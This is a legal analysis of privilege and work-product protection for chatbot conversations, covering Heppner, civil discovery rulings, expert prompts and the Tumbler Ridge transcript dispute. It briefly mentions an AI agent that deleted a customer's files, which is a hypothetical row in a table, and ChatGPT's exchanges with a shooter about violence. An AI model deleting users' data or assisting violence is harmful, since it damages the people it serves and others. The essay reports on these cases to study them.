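Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude. Claude might then "arguably" have functioned like a trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent, and the privilege extends to such agents. The remark is not binding because the decision did not depend on it. It also fits poorly with his holding on confidentiality, since Anthropic would have had the same rights to train on Heppner's chats and disclose them if he had used the same account on his lawyers' instructions. Either the lawyers' direction would have overcome that problem, or the lawyers would also have had to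 choose a product with stricter terms.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists this among the questions the ruling left open, along with lawyers' own use of AI, tools not available to the public, and providers with different privacy policies. Until courts answer these questions, a careful lawyer who wants a client to use a chatbot would probably put the instruction in writing and provide a business account whose contract prohibits training on the client's data.

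### The necessity test from Kovel

The idea that the privilege can extend to a non-lawyer comes from *United States v. Kovel* (1961). Kovel, an accountant at a law firm, had refused to answer a grand jury's questions about a client. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind trial judges in Manhattan, compared an accountant in his position to an interpreter. A client who speaks no English keeps the privilege when speaking to a lawyer through an interpreter, whether the lawyer or the client provided the interpreter. The helper must be "necessary, or at least highly useful" for the consultation between client and lawyer.

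Roth and Wexler argue that Rakoff should have applied this test and asked whether Heppner needed Claude to get legal help from his lawyers. Rakoff instead asked who had directed Heppner to use it. They are right that *Kovel* does not require the lawyer to choose the helper. In *Sampedro v. Silver Point Capital* (2020), the Second Circuit accepted a consulting firm that the client had hired, because the firm was essential to interpreting large amounts of data.

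But courts have applied the test strictly. In *United States v. Ackert* (1999), the Second Circuit refused to protect a company lawyer's conversations with an investment banker, even though they may have significantly helped the lawyer advise the company. The banker had supplied new information rather than translating what the client had said. The First Circuit requires a helper to be "nearly indispensable or serve some specialized purpose". Heppner's reports seem closer to the banker's information than to a translation, since Claude added its own analysis and his lawyers could have analyzed the charges without it.

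Roth and Wexler are less concerned with clients like Heppner than with people whose lawyers have too little time. They mention public defenders in San Francisco who risked jail for contempt rather than take on more cases. In their view, even the classic examples involve a shortage of time, because a lawyer with unlimited time could learn accounting or a foreign language. But an overworked lawyer can usually still read a client's account of the facts, if hurriedly, while a lawyer cannot learn Farsi before next week's hearing. If a shortage of time were enough, privilege would depend on how busy the lawyer was, which the client may not know when she opens the chatbot.

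A judge could limit this problem by requiring evidence of need, such as an affidavit from the lawyer. The table gives the probable results for four uses, assuming the client acted without the lawyer's direction and took reasonable care to keep the chat private.

| Use of the chatbot | Under the necessity test | Under Rakoff's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a message to a lawyer who does not speak the client's language | Probably privileged | Not privileged |
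| Sorting years of bank records before a meeting with the lawyer | Privileged if the lawyer could not realistically have managed without it | Not privileged |
| Asking for a second opinion on the lawyer's advice | Usually not privileged | Not privileged |
| Asking how to hide evidence | Not privileged | Not privileged |

The first two rows contain most of the disagreement. They also show how the ruling could hurt poorer clients, as Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) point out in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*. The paper gives hourly rates of $50 to $150 for a legal interpreter and $300 to $500 for a forensic accountant. A client who uses a chatbot for the same work may lose the privilege that a client who can pay these professionals keeps.

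Roth and Wexler acknowledge that Heppner might have lost under the necessity test too. Their criticism therefore matters more for later cases in which a client can show a real need.

### Claude as a tool

Another criticism is that Rakoff should not have treated Claude as a participant in a conversation. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, the founder of a company that makes AI tools for courts, make this argument, which *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) sets out. They would ask whether the information was privileged before the client typed it in and, if so, whether using the software waived the privilege. They think disclosure to a third party matters because a person who hears a secret can testify about it, be ordered to produce it, or choose to pass it on. They argue that Claude cannot do these things, so typing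 into Claude is more like typing into a word processor.

Comparing Claude to a word processor could have changed the result. Rakoff contrasted Heppner's reports with confidential notes that a client writes to show a lawyer, which can be privileged. If Claude were only a word processor, the reports would look much like such notes. Rakoff replied that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either. That is true, but it does not answer the narrower claim that using one does not destroy a privilege the notes would otherwise have.

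A notepad, however, does not contribute ideas. Roth and Wexler, who also think Rakoff was wrong, reject the comparison because people use chatbots to acquire expertise, as they would use a consultant. They point out that it would be odd to protect a client's chatbot sessions more than her meetings with a human expert, which must pass the necessity test. They suggest that chatbots, like legal research databases, may belong somewhere between a word processor and a human expert, and so might need a weaker showing than necessity.

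Curl and Kshirsagar accuse Rakoff of inconsistency because he treated Claude as software when he denied that it could have a professional relationship, but as a third party when he discussed confidentiality. The inconsistency is less serious than it looks, because Anthropic is a third party whether or not Claude is. Its staff can retrieve a stored conversation, and a court can order it to do so, as the copyright case showed. But the same is true of companies that store email and documents, so the provider's access alone cannot explain why a chatbot should be treated differently.

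### Cloud services with similar terms

Curl and Kshirsagar think that Heppner deserved to lose, but that Rakoff should have stopped after finding that Heppner was not communicating with a lawyer. They object to the holding on confidentiality because Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have terms similar to Anthropic's. If such terms prevent confidentiality, a client could lose the privilege in a letter to her lawyer by drafting it online.

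The American Bar Association ethics opinions they cite let lawyers send client information over such services and use generative AI if they take reasonable steps to protect that information. Courts have also looked beyond the written terms. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that an employee who used her personal email on a work computer did not waive privilege, even though her employer had a policy of monitoring internet traffic. In 2024 the Second Circuit held that Google's terms of service "did not extinguish" a user's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails against the government. That decision concerned the Fourth Amendment, not privilege, but it is hard to see why terms that leave one expectation of privacy intact should defeat another.

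Defenders of the ruling respond that a chatbot provider may train its models on what users type. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* notes that Google does this with consumer chats, and that it warns users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. The article argues that consumer email and storage have much stronger legal protection. Langan and colleagues add that researchers have extracted training text from several models, including long passages of copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a January 2026 study. A model trained on a client's chat might therefore repeat it to a stranger.

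Langan and colleagues call this risk theoretical and accept that it might be small enough to be reasonable. Books are a poor comparison for a private chat, because a popular book may appear in the training data many times. Privilege has never required perfect secrecy, and Roth and Wexler note that it can cover what a client tells an impostor she reasonably believes to be a lawyer. The warning to users is better evidence against confidentiality than the technical risk is, because a client who reads the warning and still types in a secret has been careless.

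The argument from training also depends on the product and its settings. Langan and colleagues believe that Heppner used the free version of Claude, and they note that Anthropic does not by default train on data from its commercial products. Rakoff made no finding about Heppner's version or settings. Under a better rule, courts would consider what the user did to keep the chat private, including whether he turned training off.

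### The defendant's own documents in Rule 16

Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16(b)(2)(A) seems at first to protect Heppner's reports. The rule limits what a defendant must give the prosecution before trial, exempting "reports, memoranda, or other documents made by the defendant" during the investigation or defense of the case. It lists the defendant's attorney and agents separately, so a document does not need to come from a lawyer to qualify.

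Rakoff held that the rule did not apply, because agents had seized the reports under a warrant and the prosecutors had not requested them in discovery. On this reading, Heppner could have refused to hand over the same pages if the prosecutors had asked for them. A justification for the difference is that agents need a judge's approval and probable cause for a search, while prosecutors need neither to make a discovery request. Still, a defendant who prepares his case at home has less protection than the rule's wording suggests.

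Roth and Wexler argue more broadly that, because the rule protects documents defendants make for themselves, Rakoff was wrong to limit the whole work-product doctrine to lawyers and their agents. They accept that the government could still have carried out its search and might have overcome the protection by showing a substantial need for the reports.

Langan and colleagues reply that Rakoff had to follow the Second Circuit. More than 20 years ago, in a decision about grand jury subpoenas, that court said that Rule 16(b)(2) codifies the work-product doctrine, which it described as covering material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel". That description leaves out the defendant, whom the rule names. But a trial judge cannot correct an appeals court, so this is an argument for Heppner to make on appeal.

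Two earlier decisions also support Rakoff's view. In 1981 the federal appeals court for Texas and neighboring states excluded material prepared by clients from work-product protection. A federal judge in Alabama did the same in 2017 with notes a defendant had emailed himself about what to discuss with his lawyers. Civil procedure has its own work-product rule, under which two courts have protected self-represented litigants' use of chatbots.

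### The case for the ruling

The best defense of Rakoff's decision relies on the facts before him. Heppner had capable lawyers and consulted Claude without telling them to expect anything from it, and nobody showed that the lawyers needed Claude's help. The person who claims a privilege must prove that it applies. Ruling for Heppner on work product would also have required Rakoff to depart from the Second Circuit's description of the doctrine.

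A requirement that a lawyer direct the work is also easier to apply than a test of necessity, and closer to the predictability the Supreme Court asked for in *Upjohn*. A client can know whether her lawyer asked her to use a chatbot, without having to guess whether a judge will later think she needed to. The requirement also makes it harder to claim privilege for an ordinary document by running it through a chatbot and calling the result preparation for a meeting with counsel.

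After an accident, an engineer at an AI company might ask a chatbot whether the company could face charges. If she does this on her own, investigators in a federal criminal case could probably read the conversation under Rakoff's reasoning. If the company's lawyers direct the same research on a secure account, they have a plausible claim of privilege. The rule is clear, but it favors companies that call their lawyers early, and investigators may lose the frank first account that would have helped them most.

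These arguments support the result and the emphasis on direction by a lawyer. They give much less support to the holding on confidentiality, which Rakoff did not need in order to decide the case. That holding also makes the privilege harder to predict, because providers rewrite their policies and few users read them.

Rakoff's ruling has not yet reached an appeals court. A jury convicted Heppner on all counts on May 7, 2026, after a three-week trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-GWG Holdings Chair Found Guilty of Looting $150 Million* (2026). *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (Kelly, 2026) reports that he was due to be sentenced in October, but the court postponed the hearing without a new date after he changed lawyers. He reportedly plans to appeal. A defendant normally can't appeal a conviction until after sentencing, so a Second Circuit decision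 may be a long way off. Even then, the judges could avoid the privilege question by finding that the reports made no difference to the verdict.

### United States v. Kim and what happens after a search

Heppner's documents came from his home, but investigators can also get records from the AI provider. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused Richard Kim, the former head of the startup Zero Edge, of taking about $4 million of its funds for cryptocurrency trades and online gambling (*Tech Company CEO Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*). In June 2026 the government had a warrant requiring OpenAI to turn over Kim's ChatGPT records.

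Kim's lawyers asked Judge Lorna Schofield to quash the warrant. According to *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* (Lee, 2026), they argued that the records would reveal privileged work product and the substance of his conversations with them. Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she had decided, and on June 22 she refused to quash the warrant. Best Lawyers reports that she did not rule on whether any chats were privileged, and left Kim free to claim privilege over specific items later.

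Her decision follows the usual practice. Roth and Wexler cite a 2025 ruling by a federal court in Washington that found judges had uniformly rejected attempts to use privilege to block warrants for online accounts before the search. The judge does not have the messages at that stage and cannot tell a request for a recipe from a summary of a lawyer's advice. With a valid warrant, the government therefore gets all the records it covers, and the privilege dispute is about who may then read them.

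One way to handle this is for the government to assign a filter team of lawyers and agents who have no other role in the case. The team reads the material first and passes on only what is not privileged, and a judge resolves disputes. The federal appeals court in Atlanta approved a filter procedure in 2021. Defense lawyers have reason to be wary, because the team works for the government prosecuting their client, and a mistake can reveal the defense strategy.

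A judge can instead appoint a special master, usually an outside lawyer, to do the sorting, as a federal court in Arizona did in 2018. A special master is more independent but adds cost and delay. The judge can also read disputed documents in private, which would be practical for Heppner's 31 documents but probably not for years of ChatGPT history. Heppner's case needed no sorting, because his lawyers had identified the documents and the prosecutors had agreed to wait for Rakoff's ruling.

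Chat histories make filtering harder because a search for the lawyer's name would miss a prompt such as "my attorney thinks the July transfer is the problem", which reveals legal advice without naming anyone. Kim's lawyers could recognize it, so a good procedure would let them examine the records and list their objections before the trial team sees anything. They would then have to explain why each disputed chat is privileged. Schofield does not have to follow Rakoff, but if she agreed with his view of confidentiality, very little in an ordinary consumer account would be privileged. Published reports up to early December 2026 show neither an appeal by Kim nor a later ruling on particular chats.

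A broader privilege for AI conversations would therefore not stop the police from collecting them. Police could still seize an account with a warrant, and a judge could decide after that which parts they may use. But a bereaved family or a safety agency without search powers has to rely on a subpoena or a discovery request, which the privilege holder can refuse before anyone outside has seen the transcript.

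## Civil rulings that protected chatbot use in litigation

On February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff ruled against Heppner from the bench, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a former employee hand over records of her ChatGPT use. Civil judges in Colorado, Texas and New York have since protected other litigants who prepared their cases with a chatbot. The judges relied on the work-product doctrine rather than attorney-client privilege, so their rulings do little to protect conversations unrelated to a lawsuit.

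### Warner v. Gilbarco

Sohyon Warner sued her former employer, the fuel-pump maker Gilbarco, for discrimination and retaliation, and represented herself after her relationship with her lawyers broke down. Gilbarco questioned her at length about AI during her deposition, then asked the court to make her produce "all documents and information concerning her use of third-party AI tools" in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan denied the request and wrote that the company's "preoccupation with Plaintiff's use of AI needs to abate".

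Patti's first reason was that Gilbarco filed its motion late and without a good excuse, on December 23, 2025, after discovery had closed on December 5. He gave the rest of his reasoning in the alternative, and a magistrate judge's order does not bind other courts, so later judges have cited *Warner* only because they found it persuasive.

Patti based his work-product ruling on the wording of Rule 26(b)(3), which covers a party's own preparation. He also thought Warner's AI use was irrelevant to whether Gilbarco had discriminated against her, or at most too marginally relevant to justify the intrusion.

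Gilbarco argued that Warner had waived any protection by typing her thoughts into ChatGPT. Patti applied the usual rule that disclosure waives work-product protection only if it reaches an adversary or is likely to. He added that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have "administrators somewhere in the background". If ChatGPT is only a tool, typing into it discloses nothing to anyone.

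OpenAI is still a third party, as Anthropic was in *Heppner*. The law firm Nelson Mullins objects in National Law Review's *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026) that a program that sends its input to a vendor's servers is not like a word processor. Patti did not need the comparison, because even if Warner had disclosed her strategy to OpenAI, OpenAI was not her adversary and had no reason to pass it to Gilbarco. The comparison would matter much more in a dispute over attorney-client privilege.

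This reasoning assumes the provider has no stake in the lawsuit. A parent who sues OpenAI over a child's death and plans the case in ChatGPT is storing her strategy with her opponent. She could argue that OpenAI's lawyers have no right to look at it, but she could hardly claim to have kept it from an adversary.

Patti also denied Warner's request for two reports from Gilbarco's internal investigations. He read them privately and found that the company had prepared them in anticipation of litigation, so both attorney-client privilege and work product protection applied. Gilbarco had given Warner the names of the employees its investigators interviewed, and she could have deposed them but did not. This part of the order may matter more than the part about ChatGPT to anyone investigating an incident at an AI company, because a company's own investigation often produces the best account of what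 went wrong.

### How other courts extended the reasoning

The fullest explanation of why a chatbot session can be work product comes from *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), the Colorado case in which a magistrate judge restricted the use of AI tools with confidential documents. Archie Morgan, a self-represented former manager, was suing V2X for discrimination. The company wanted to know which AI tool he was using so it could check whether its documents were safe there. As the law firm Reed Smith points out, Morgan's prompts and outputs were not directly at issue, so the judge wrote more about them than she needed to.

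Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of the US District Court for the District of Colorado relied on the text and history of Rule 26(b)(3). Before 1970, some courts protected only lawyers' work, and that year the drafters amended the rule to include material prepared by the parties themselves. She distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case and because Heppner had acted apart from his lawyers, which someone who is "simultaneously the party and the advocate" cannot do.

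Braswell also disagreed with Rakoff about confidentiality. Like his critics, she compared chatbot conversations to email stored with a provider, which courts have treated as private. She thought the argument for privacy was arguably stronger for chatbots, which "simulate empathy, foster trust" and draw out sensitive information. That explains why people confide in chatbots, but it is a weaker reason to think they are right to expect confidentiality, especially when the provider warns them otherwise in its policy.

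On waiver, she reasoned that an adversary is very unlikely to obtain a chat "absent some legal process to compel it". The exception for legal process is necessary, even though it looks circular at first because opponents in discovery use legal process. If the possibility of a subpoena were enough for waiver, a litigant would lose protection for trial notes by keeping them in an online document or emailing them to herself.

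*Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital* extended this protection to a user who had a lawyer. Kris Tate, an executive of the company that brought the suit, discussed the case with ChatGPT on his own initiative. On June 3, 2026, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court read the chats privately, ordered the company to produce a few pages that were not work product, and protected the rest. He agreed with *Warner* and *Morgan* and expressly disagreed with *Heppner*.

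Dorfman applied a Texas rule that protects material prepared, or mental impressions developed, "by or for a party" in anticipation of litigation. ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026) attributes the whole result to that wording and advises lawyers not to rely on *Tate* outside Texas. That advice seems too cautious for civil cases, because the federal rule also covers what a party prepares. The Texas rule is broader mainly because it protects a party's mental impressions directly, whereas the federal rule starts from documents and tangible things. A federal judge could therefore reach the same result for a represented litigant, but as of June 2026 ACEDS knew of no federal judge who had done so.

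Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, try to reconcile the rulings by saying that the civil courts have all distinguished *Heppner* because Heppner acted apart from his lawyers. But Patti's order does not mention *Heppner*, and Tate also acted without his lawyers' direction. *Tate* and *Heppner* do conflict about represented clients, although *Tate* is a state civil case and *Heppner* is a federal criminal case. Dorfman's ruling is also a brief minute entry that he did not intend to be final.

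The day after *Tate*, a New York judge ruled on a subpoena sent directly to OpenAI. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) describes a dispute between Alpha Tech Lending and its former president, John Recchio. This is the same case as *Assini v. Hayward* (2026), decided by the New York Supreme Court in Nassau County, a trial court. The caption lists both Alpha Tech Lending and Recchio, and the judge and date match.

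Recchio was representing himself. The plaintiffs subpoenaed the prompts, uploads and outputs behind his court filings and his messages to them, plus every chat that mentioned them, the company or the claims in the case. Justice Rhonda Fischer found *Morgan* persuasive and quashed the subpoena. She also warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation and directed him to the state's new court rules on AI.

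Fischer noted that New York protects only material prepared "solely in anticipation of litigation" and that an opponent can overcome the protection by showing a substantial need. She did not explain how every chat covered by the subpoena met the "solely" requirement. A chat that mentions Alpha Tech Lending could be about running a competing business, not preparing for trial. Dorfman read the chats and released the unprotected pages, which was more precise, but a judge can do that only when somebody has collected the chats.

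The plaintiffs' lawyer said they would appeal. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counted at least eight opinions on litigants' AI use in about four months, all from trial-level courts, and found no appellate review by mid-2026. One of the eight, *Tym v. Cerno*, adopted Braswell's reasoning "at this time and for this case only". The most important ruling since August, on an expert witness's prompts, also came from a trial court.

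### Why work product is narrower than a privilege for conversations

If a patient asks a chatbot about chest pain in March and decides in June to sue her doctor, work product may cover what she types in June about her claim. The doctor's lawyers can still ask for the March chat, because she did not write it to prepare for litigation. TechSpot lists health worries and emotional support among the topics people discuss with chatbots because they believe the conversation is private. Most of these people never expect to be in court, so work product does not protect their chats.

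| Transcript | Does work product apply? |
|---|---|
| A litigant's chats about how to argue her case | Probably in a civil case, if she represents herself; less certain if she has a lawyer |
| A teenager's conversations about suicide | No, because nobody expected a lawsuit |
| The log of an agent that deleted a customer's files | No, because the software made it in the ordinary course of business |
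| The log of an agent that sorted a litigant's documents for trial | Possibly, but not the documents themselves |
| Tests that a company's lawyer ordered for a particular lawsuit | Probably |
| Tests that the company runs before every release | Probably not |

Even when the doctrine applies, a court can order disclosure if the opponent shows substantial need. That need is hard to show in an employment case like Warner's, because the employer has its own records and can question the plaintiff. It is easier to show in a dispute about what a chatbot told someone, since the transcript may be the only reliable record.

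The rule gives extra protection to the mental impressions of an attorney or other representative, and Braswell accepted that it does not mention the party herself. Vyas (2026), in *Confidentiality of AI Conversations*, argues that this protection should extend to self-represented litigants and cover both their prompts and the chatbot's replies. Otherwise, a litigant who cannot afford a lawyer could have to reveal reasoning that a lawyer would have kept secret for her.

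Protecting the replies makes sense when they reveal what the litigant asked. If a chatbot answers with five ways to explain a missed deadline, the other side can guess what worries the litigant. Vyas also suggests that judges could exclude such chats under Federal Rule 403, which applies when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the value of the evidence, but the opponent would already have read them by then.

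### What litigants still had to disclose

Braswell gave Morgan ten days to name every AI platform he had used with V2X's confidential documents. Morgan had argued that his choice of software would reveal his strategy, but he did not explain how. A company that has handed over personnel files has a good reason to ask where they went, and it would learn little about a discrimination claim from the name of a chatbot such as Claude.

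The Texas order was more intrusive. Dorfman told Tate's company to list, by stamped page number, every document from discovery that it had shared with ChatGPT. He wanted to know whether anyone had violated the protective order, and he left open what he would do if someone had. Typing confidential documents into ChatGPT can violate such an order even when it does not waive any legal protection, because these orders usually prohibit disclosure to anyone not on a list of permitted people, whether or not that person is an adversary.

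As ACEDS points out, such a list also shows the opponent which documents the other side considered important. In *Sporck v. Peil* (1985), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia treated a lawyer's selection of documents from a large production as work product for that reason. Braswell cited *Sporck* but did not have to decide how broadly it applied. A judge could protect both interests by reading the list privately and telling the opponent only about the confidential documents on it.

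Courts are also changing protective orders to restrict the use of AI tools. Baker Donelson reports that the court in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* prohibited the parties from uploading even non-confidential discovery material to public AI tools, but allowed closed and secure ones. One of its reasons was that nobody can practically retrieve data once a provider has used it to train a model.

Braswell acknowledged that her clause would exclude most, if not all, free and inexpensive AI tools, and that this "disadvantages pro se litigants", meaning people without lawyers. Under the same clause in a lawsuit over a chatbot's behavior, plaintiffs with a large firm could use its business AI account to search millions of chat logs, while a family representing itself would have to read them.

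### An expert's prompts and AI evaluation results

Judges have been less protective of experts. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, an environmental group is suing over the risk of flooding at a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert, the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, testified that she had used "AI as a sieve". Her research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search the companies' documents for ones she should read.

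On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish of the federal district court in Connecticut ordered the group to disclose the prompts that Oreskes and her team used. He considered the way she narrowed down the documents part of her methodology, which an opponent may examine. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) described the order as apparently the first federal ruling of its kind.

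District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order on November 20 and added another reason, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). Rule 26 requires an expert's report to state the basis for her opinions, and Oliver held that the prompts were part of that basis. Under his reasoning, which does not bind other judges, the expert's side must disclose the prompts with the report even if the opponent hasn't asked for them. The foundation has until December 18, 2026 to comply, but it told Shell last year that nobody had stored the experimental prompts.

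The ruling matters for AI safety because a party can also present evaluation results through an expert. Suppose an expert testifies that a chatbot encouraged self-harm in five test conversations. If she ran ten, the failure rate was 50%, and if she ran 5,000, it was 0.1%. The opponent needs all the prompts and outputs to determine the rate, and also needs the model's version, settings and any hidden instructions. If another AI model graded the conversations or selected which ones the expert read, the instructions for that model are closely analogous to Kaurov's prompts.

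An evaluator who might testify should therefore keep every run, including abandoned ones. Some evaluators will worry that disclosure will spoil their tests, because a provider could train its next model on the questions. A protective order that keeps the questions from the provider's engineers would reduce that risk and still let the provider's expert check the results.

A party can still avoid much of this disclosure by having someone else do the testing. The federal rules largely protect an expert whom a party consults but does not call as a witness, and they also protect lawyers who test a model themselves. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a federal judge in California held in August 2024 that prompts the authors' lawyers wrote to investigate ChatGPT were opinion work product. The authors had to disclose the prompts and settings behind the outputs used in their complaint, but not their unsuccessful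 tests. Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that in May 2025 another judge of the same court protected lawyers' prompts and the resulting outputs in a case against Anthropic.

OpenAI could at least test its own models to see whether the authors had selected unusual results. A family that suspects a provider of doing the same would find it harder to check, particularly if the provider had retired the model. The expert rule would help the family if the provider's witness had relied on the full set of tests, but not if the provider's lawyers had run the tests and shown the witness only the favorable ones. A judge could give the family's expert access to the old model, if the provider still has it.

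### Litigation privilege in England

The closest English equivalent of work product is litigation privilege. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, restated the test in *Three Rivers* (2004). Litigation must be in progress or reasonably contemplated, it must be adversarial, and it must be the sole or dominant purpose of the communication. A party can claim the privilege without having a lawyer. Unlike with American work product, an opponent cannot overcome the privilege by showing substantial need.

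The dominant-purpose test can help people who investigate accidents. In *Waugh v. British Railways Board* (1979), the widow of a railway worker killed in a collision wanted the board's internal accident report. The board had prepared it both to improve safety and to defend itself in court. The House of Lords ordered disclosure because litigation was not the report's dominant purpose. An AI company that investigated an incident partly to fix its model could lose a claim to litigation privilege in England for the same reason.

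English privilege also depends on confidentiality, so it can be lost even if the material never reaches an adversary. In a 2026 decision about lawyers' misuse of AI, the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, remarked that putting client documents into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain and waives privilege. The remark was not necessary to the decision and does not bind the higher courts. It is also exaggerated, because OpenAI stores chats but does not publish them. If other English judges accepted it, a litigant in Warner's position could lose her protection by using an ordinary ChatGPT account.

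## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: access to a dead user's transcripts

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then killed herself. She had talked about violence with ChatGPT. Her victims' families, the provincial government, a privacy commissioner and OpenAI have since argued over who may read those conversations. Unlike litigants such as Warner and Recchio, she cannot go to court to protect her chats, and nobody has appeared in court on her behalf.

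### From the ban to the lawsuits

OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 because of its violent content, but did not alert the police. She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT until the shooting. The Lethbridge Herald's *Family sues OpenAI over mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026) reports that the company came forward after the killings to tell the police about the ban, and disclosed the second account later. In the spring, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not reported the banned account.

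The parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived a gunshot to the head, filed the first suit in March in the British Columbia Supreme Court, a trial court. Seven suits in California followed in April, according to Narcity's *Lawsuits depict details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more in early September. Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) quotes the province's premier, David Eby, as saying that OpenAI caused the new suits by walking away from mediation.

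British Columbia announced its own suit, in federal court in San Francisco, on September 21. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested that allegation. Niki Sharma, then the attorney general, said that OpenAI had refused the province's request for the chat history and that "we should all be asking them why."

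OpenAI may have had a good reason to refuse, because a company has no meaningful privacy policy if it gives a user's conversations to any government that asks without a court order. But the refusal meant that the province had to draft its complaint about the conversation apparently without being allowed to read it.

### Judge Corley's ruling on sealing

By the fall, court papers in the California cases quoted the chats, and OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep those papers sealed. US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the Northern District of California denied most of that request on December 3, 2026. Refusenik's *Federal Judge Forces OpenAI to Reveal Massacre Chatbot Records* (2026) calls the case *In re Tumbler Ridge Shooting Litigation* and describes the documents as complaints and briefs that quote the logs. If that description is right, the public will get the passages lawyers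 chose to quote, which may be a small part of the full chat history.

Federal courts presume that the public may read what parties file. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, a party that wants to seal a complaint or major motion must give compelling reasons, supported by specific facts, that outweigh this presumption. A lower standard, good cause, applies to filings that have little to do with the merits, such as most discovery motions. Material the parties exchange but never file does not become public. A provider can therefore keep a transcript private fairly easily until a plaintiff quotes it in a complaint or major motion.

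According to The Canadian Press, Corley found that OpenAI and Altman had not "met their burden". She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already published many of the messages. The magazine *Mother Jones* had described some of the chats in September and November, quoting unnamed sources.

OpenAI based its argument for sealing on the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act. The argument about the investigation failed because the RCMP had not asked for sealing. Police who fear that publication will influence a witness can tell the judge themselves, and a company that is being sued is poorly placed to do it for them. The provincial government, which might also have wanted to protect the investigation, opposed sealing.

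Corley called the argument from provincial privacy law a "vague reference". She added that the motions had been pending for more than a month and that no person or body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. The lack of objections is a fair answer to OpenAI, which had to prove its case, but it is weaker evidence that nobody has such an interest. Van Rootselaar is dead, and a classmate or relative named in the chats may not know it. The same problem arose in the copyright case, where users could not object to the release of logs they did not know were in the sample. British Columbia's Privacy Act would have been little help to Van Rootselaar's family anyway, because the right to sue under it ends when the person whose privacy is at issue dies.

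Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. She did not hold that the Act never applies to chatbots, so another provider could still argue that it does, with a better account of how its service works. Other judges need not follow her ruling.

Corley allowed narrow redactions that the plaintiffs had requested. They cover advice about making explosives and other weapons. The Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) writes in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* that they also cover some names, for safety reasons. Corley ordered the release of the rest on December 8 and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a "narrowly tailored proposal" for filing the weapons material under seal. The plaintiffs had also asked her to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She refused because a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to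 someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

The redactions serve the public well but make safety research harder. Anyone studying why ChatGPT's safeguards failed would most want to see the passages about weapons, which will stay sealed. A court can let a plaintiff's expert read them under a protective order, but an outside researcher ordinarily has no standing to ask for that access.

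Corley did not decide whether any privilege covers the chats. The parties disputed only whether the public could read them, and the plaintiffs could use them either way.

### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, when few people had email. The Act restricts two kinds of provider that serve the public. Electronic communication services, such as email companies, let users send or receive messages. Remote computing services store or process data for customers. Neither kind may knowingly disclose the contents of customers' communications unless an exception applies, and the government generally needs a warrant to obtain them.

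Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that chatbot companies fall into at least one of these categories. Courts have accepted for over 20 years that data sent between a browser and a website is an electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as the contents of communications. She cites the surveillance experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who argue from the Act's legislative history that a prompt can be the contents of a communication even if no second person receives it.

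Pfefferkorn also points out that the federal agent who sought the 2025 warrant for the person who wrote the *Star Trek* prompt cited the Act, but did not specify which kind of provider OpenAI was. She concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template.

A message can be an electronic communication even if the company that receives it is not a covered provider. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that JetBlue was neither kind of provider when it collected passengers' data through its website, because it sold flights rather than communication services. ChatGPT looks more like a computing service than an airline does, but OpenAI still receives the prompts for itself. If OpenAI counts as the intended recipient, the Act lets it consent to disclosure, much as a person who receives a letter may show it to someone else.

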